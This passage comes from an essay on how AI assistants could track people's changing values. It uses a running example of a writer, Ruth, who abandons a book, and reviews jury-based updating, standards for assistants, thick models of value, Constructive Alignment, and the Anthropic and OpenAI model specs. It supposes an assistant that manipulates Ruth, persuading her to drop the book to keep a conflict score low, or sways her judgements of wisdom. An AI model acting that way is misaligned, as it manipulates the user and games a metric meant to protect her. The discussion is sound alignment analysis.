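Multiplying weights by ratings and adding up, the traditionalist gives "yes" 3.9 and "no" −1.7. The progressive gives them −2.6 and 3.0.

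Freedman then estimated each simulated person's weights from their choices and used the estimates to rank pairs of new answers. The estimates ranked 91% of pairs correctly for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st.

Juries of 30 then voted on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, all four rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came equally from all three centuries, this happened in only one of three cases. Two of the rules were plurality voting, which counts only first choices, and instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the least popular answers one by one. Under both, the mixed jury's most frequent choice on gender equality and marriage was the 16th-century jury's favourite, though on marriage it chose that answer in fewer than half of the 200 random draws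 of jurors. Under the other two rules, which take more account of how jurors rank all the answers, it usually chose the 20th-century jury's favourite on these questions. The choice of voting rule may therefore determine which century's view wins.

These tests show that the parts fit together, but Freedman made them easier by using the same six concerns to create the simulated people and to model them. The simulated people therefore couldn't care about anything the model left out. Real people might come to care about something the original scoring functions can't express, and learning new weights wouldn't fix that.

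Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury can fall behind the population. Suppose developers recruit new jurors at regular intervals and keep those from the last ω rounds, and the population's values move by at most δ per round. Then

distance between jury and population ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

The last term arises because the average juror joined (ω − 1)/2 rounds ago. If δ is 0.02, keeping five rounds of jurors adds at most 0.04, and keeping eleven adds at most 0.1, on a scale where 2 means everyone has reversed their values. Keeping more rounds also makes the jury larger, which reduces sampling error, so the best number of rounds balances the two effects. The proof measures distance only within the original scoring functions, so it also doesn't cover any new concern.

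The method is for populations, so it could miss a change in Ruth's values. If she switches from writing to gardening in the same year that a neighbour does the opposite, the population's values stay the same. Freedman's model also doesn't distinguish between individuals changing their minds and new people replacing old ones.

One could adapt the idea to a single person by making a jury of Ruth's selves from the five most recent years, with majority voting. In the year she gave up the book, the four selves who loved it would outvote the new one. The selves who loved it would still win three to two the next year, and the assistant would stop booking archive visits only in the third year. This would protect her from a decision made in a bad fortnight, but it would infuriate her if she had already thought about it for a year.

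Freedman's method accepts any change that shows up in the new answers. It works equally well forwards and backwards in time, which is why a historical test makes sense, but the same procedure would also return a 21st-century jury to 16th-century views if people's views moved that way. Freedman contrasts this with a project called ProgressGym, which tries to predict where moral progress is heading. Following the data spares developers from deciding what counts as progress. But if people's views shifted because AI systems had influenced them, the next update would build that shift into the system. Freedman acknowledges that choosing the jurors, the questions and the voting rule involves moral decisions, and that the process could look democratic while producing unrepresentative results.

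### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem starts with using preferences as the target of alignment. They challenge four assumptions, which they call the preferentist approach.

| Assumption | Their main objection | What they suggest instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function | People depart from this in systematic ways, and hold values they can't weigh against each other | Models of how people build preferences from their reasons and values |
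| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too | An agent can be rational without doing so, and the theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable | Tools with a limited scope, and systems that reason about what they ought to do |
| Aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences | Preferences change and conflict, so it's unclear what to satisfy | Standards suited to the system's role |
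| Aligning AI with many people means satisfying their combined preferences | Preferences are hard to compare between people, whose interests and uses for AI differ | Many systems, each with standards that the people affected have agreed on |

The third assumption is the one that matters for Ruth. If she gave up the book because she had learned that its central claim was false, the assistant could follow the preferences she would have with full information. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this doesn't help with what they call genuine value change, where the new preferences are neither better informed nor more rational than the old ones. Ruth may know exactly what she knew five years ago but care about different things.

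"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. The assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers, but this is separate from learning how to help someone who has those preferences. The paper also accepts that maximising a learned score is reasonable for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how they would trade cost against quality.

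They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When annotators compare two answers, they usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would want for themselves. Their choices are evidence about a standard, which the reward model learns to approximate. This seems right, and it makes the proposal less radical than it first sounds, because developers could keep the training method and change what they ask annotators to judge.

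Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would not assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a wish expressed in one situation applies in another. When a choice is hard, it would help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It would respect the values behind a person's requests, which can sometimes take priority over the requests themselves, and would let those values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It would also respect other people.

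For Ruth, the assistant might free up her mornings at once, since that is easy to undo. It could ask whether she wants to cancel the archive visits or postpone them, and mention that the archive has a six-month waiting list. If she chooses to cancel, it cancels them. Like a good secretary, it can do this without a theory about which of her conflicting preferences has authority over the other.

Roles also explain why the right amount of resistance varies. An editor with a contract and a deadline should probably try to talk Ruth into finishing, but her calendar assistant shouldn't unless she has asked it to. A therapist might spend several sessions finding out what happened before saying anything about the book. If all three tried to maximise the satisfaction of Ruth's preferences, they would have no obvious reason to behave differently.

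But standards change too, and somebody has to choose them. A secretary in 1950 might have thought it proper to consult Ruth's husband first. An AI trained on the standards of that time would have locked in those standards instead of Ruth's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they can't give a final list of standards. They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on them.

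This is still progress, because standards for assistants are public, people can argue about them in general terms, and they probably change more slowly than one person's wishes. Developers could even update them with something like Freedman's jury, asking new participants how an assistant should behave. But some of the hardest questions come up again when an assistant has to apply the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant should let values change through "normatively acceptable" exploration, reflection, choice or even drift. The assistant then needs to know which changes are acceptable, and for this they refer to Ammann's work on when a change of values is legitimate. An assistant that had talked Ruth out of the book would have broken the rule against manipulation, but that rule doesn't determine what the assistant should do now that she no longer wants to write.

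### Recording why someone wants something

A ranking shows that Ruth now puts her grandchildren above the book, but it doesn't show why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a general weakness of preferences. Someone who puts career before family looks the same whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. The paper also finds written principles too vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI instructed to be helpful could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or only explain the ideas. The instruction doesn't determine which, so the model has to rely on patterns in its training data.

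One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which put some structure on what can count as a value without saying which values people should have. This structure is like a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. In one version, values are the things someone pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, provided they matter to that person for more than their usefulness. "Getting rich" wouldn't qualify if the person only wants money for other things. If a user wants to live healthily, an assistant might find out that they care about feeling lively and enjoying exercise, and stop recommending blood tests.

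The assistant could learn a good deal about Ruth from this. Suppose that in her work she attended to whether the fishermen's stories would survive their deaths. If she has started recording those stories for a local museum, she still holds that value even though she has given up the book. The assistant could help her with the recordings and wouldn't have to treat what happened in March as a change of heart.

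Edelman and colleagues also want to separate changes that people would endorse on reflection from drift and manipulation. They draw on philosophical theories in which a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission, or explains when each of two conflicting values should come first. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as parts of respect. Ruth might realise that she had valued finishing what she started without asking whether it was worth finishing.

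I doubt that every acceptable change fits this pattern. People stop liking things and can't always say what error they have corrected. An assistant that treated changes without a good explanation as suspect would be hard on anyone who had simply had enough. It would also favour people who are articulate or good at inventing reasons afterwards.

The best evidence is for Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and about what they would pay attention to in deciding. Some people who first wanted the reply to quote the Bible against abortion turned out to care about whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from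 one value to another in that situation. These judgements form a graph, which an algorithm uses to find the values that the group considers wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it measures whether people accept a group decision. It doesn't show whether the method can follow one person's values over ten years, or whether an assistant that used the results would serve people better. The method also doesn't cover choosing replies based on the winning values. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

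An AI could also manipulate people's judgements about wisdom. If the assistant talked Ruth out of the book, she might sincerely say that she had become wiser. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation.

### Governing how values change

Kanwal and Tran complain that *Full-Stack Alignment* mostly describes what a good arrangement would look like and gives no way to train a system to produce it. Their own proposal, Constructive Alignment, is the set of five limits on AI systems whose rule about beliefs could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's.

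Besides dividing preferences into layers, they argue that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including when they are asked about them. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the facts are the same. If so, an interview like the one Klingefjord and colleagues used may help create some of the values it finds. An assistant that keeps asking Ruth whether she still enjoys writing may do the same.

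One of the limits concerns conflict between layers. Let D(t) measure how strongly a person's layers of preference disagree at time t. Kanwal and Tran add up the disagreement over the whole period,

total conflict = D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + …

where γ is at most 1, and can be set lower to give distant conflict less weight. The total must stay below a limit. Their example is someone who works long hours to support a family and so never sees them. The person should revise the practical goal of earning more, so that it serves the deeper commitment again.

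Ruth's case shows how this could go wrong. Suppose she is torn between the book and her grandchildren, with a disagreement of 0.5 each week, and γ is 1. Over twenty weeks, the total is 10. If the assistant persuades her to drop the book after four weeks, the total is 2. The assistant can therefore stay under a limit of 5 by ending the conflict early, and the total is the same whichever side gives way. The working-hours example suggests that the deeper commitment should win, but the formula doesn't include depth, and both of Ruth's commitments are deep.

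Only the other limits could stop the assistant. The limit on later dissatisfaction wouldn't, because Ruth would satisfy it if she ended up content, just as the converted Bob does. The limit on making her beliefs less accurate might not either, because honest persuasion needn't do that. It might help to require the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants, for instance by keeping her notes and her place at the archive. The cap on influence would help most, but its effect depends entirely on where someone sets it.

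Kanwal and Tran also admit that comparing people with how they would have developed without the system is a poor guide when they were already on a harmful path, as with addiction or violence. They suggest making requirements stricter as a system's influence grows. That seems sensible, because an app that suggests recipes doesn't need a model of Ruth's deepest commitments, while an agent that controls her calendar for nine years might. They have not tested any of this experimentally. The assistant would also have to estimate her layers of preference and her beliefs from what she does and says.

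### What developers tell their models

Although these proposals are not yet mature, Anthropic and OpenAI already publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Both documents resemble the standards for a good assistant more than a record of anyone's preferences. Anthropic treats its document as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave.

Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, ask Claude to attend to five things when it helps someone:

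- what the person is asking for, interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally"
- the deeper goals behind the request
- unstated standards that the answer should meet
- the person's right to make decisions about their own life
- the person's wellbeing, including their long-term flourishing

Ruth's request is clear enough, so the first and fourth considerations favour cancelling the visits. The second and fifth give Claude a reason to wonder whether she is all right. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to balance these considerations. They say it can express concern about a risky personal venture but should respect the person's decision. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it shouldn't assume too much about what a person "really" wants, or check in more than necessary on simple tasks. So Claude would probably ask Ruth one question and then do as she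 says.

That is good behaviour if Ruth has thought it over, and reasonable if she has had a bad fortnight. None of the five considerations is about what a person used to want, so her nine years of work count only as evidence of her current goals and what would be good for her.

Askell and Carlsmith use endorsement on reflection more narrowly, saying that it is fine for people to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if they have said that they want to improve, doing everything for them would be a mistake. This narrower use of idealised preferences avoids most of the problems with predicting a person's ideal values, but what a person would endorse can still depend on when they reflect. Ruth might have been glad nine years ago of an assistant that nagged her to write, and would now find it unbearable.

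The rules on influence are stricter. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses, flatter people, or encourage them to depend on it when that isn't in their interest. Askell and Carlsmith point out that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. If Claude had worn Ruth down with soothing remarks about the book, it would have violated several of these rules.

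OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announces a version of its Model Spec document organised around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company wants its models to go beyond specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation of its approach and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A new subsection of the Model Spec explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view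 of what someone intends and prefers.

An agent with memory would face Ruth's problem in practice. Hers may have hundreds of notes about the book and a single instruction to stop. It will keep steering her back to the archive if it gives the notes too much weight, but if it ignores them, it won't notice that stopping is unusual for her and might be worth asking about.

OpenAI and Anthropic now both rely more on judgement than on detailed rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has dropped most of its rules about style. Askell and Carlsmith explain Anthropic's reasons, which also partly answer the complaint that written principles are too loose. Strict rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, and training a model on a narrow rule can affect its behaviour much more broadly. For example, a model that must always recommend professional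 help when a conversation turns emotional might learn that it is the kind of thing that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. Askell and Carlsmith accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to check.

Examples of hard cases matter a great deal if models are to use judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec similar in philosophy to the old one, but objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Examples about someone like Ruth would be useful, especially if they varied how she came to give up the book while keeping her instruction the same.

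Publishing a standard also doesn't ensure that a model meets it. Askell and Carlsmith's document comes with a warning that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Users' ratings can work against these standards, since people often reward the kinds of influence that the documents forbid.

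The companies also write the standards themselves. OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that build on its models set their own within them, and users direct the model within both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted everyone with a stake to agree on the standards, but Ruth has had no say. The standards will also change. Askell and Carlsmith call theirs "a perpetual work in progress" and expect parts of it to look misguided later. A company might rewrite its document several times over a nine-year project, so the assistant that receives Ruth's instruction in March could have quite different standards for when to let her stop than the one that helped her begin her book.
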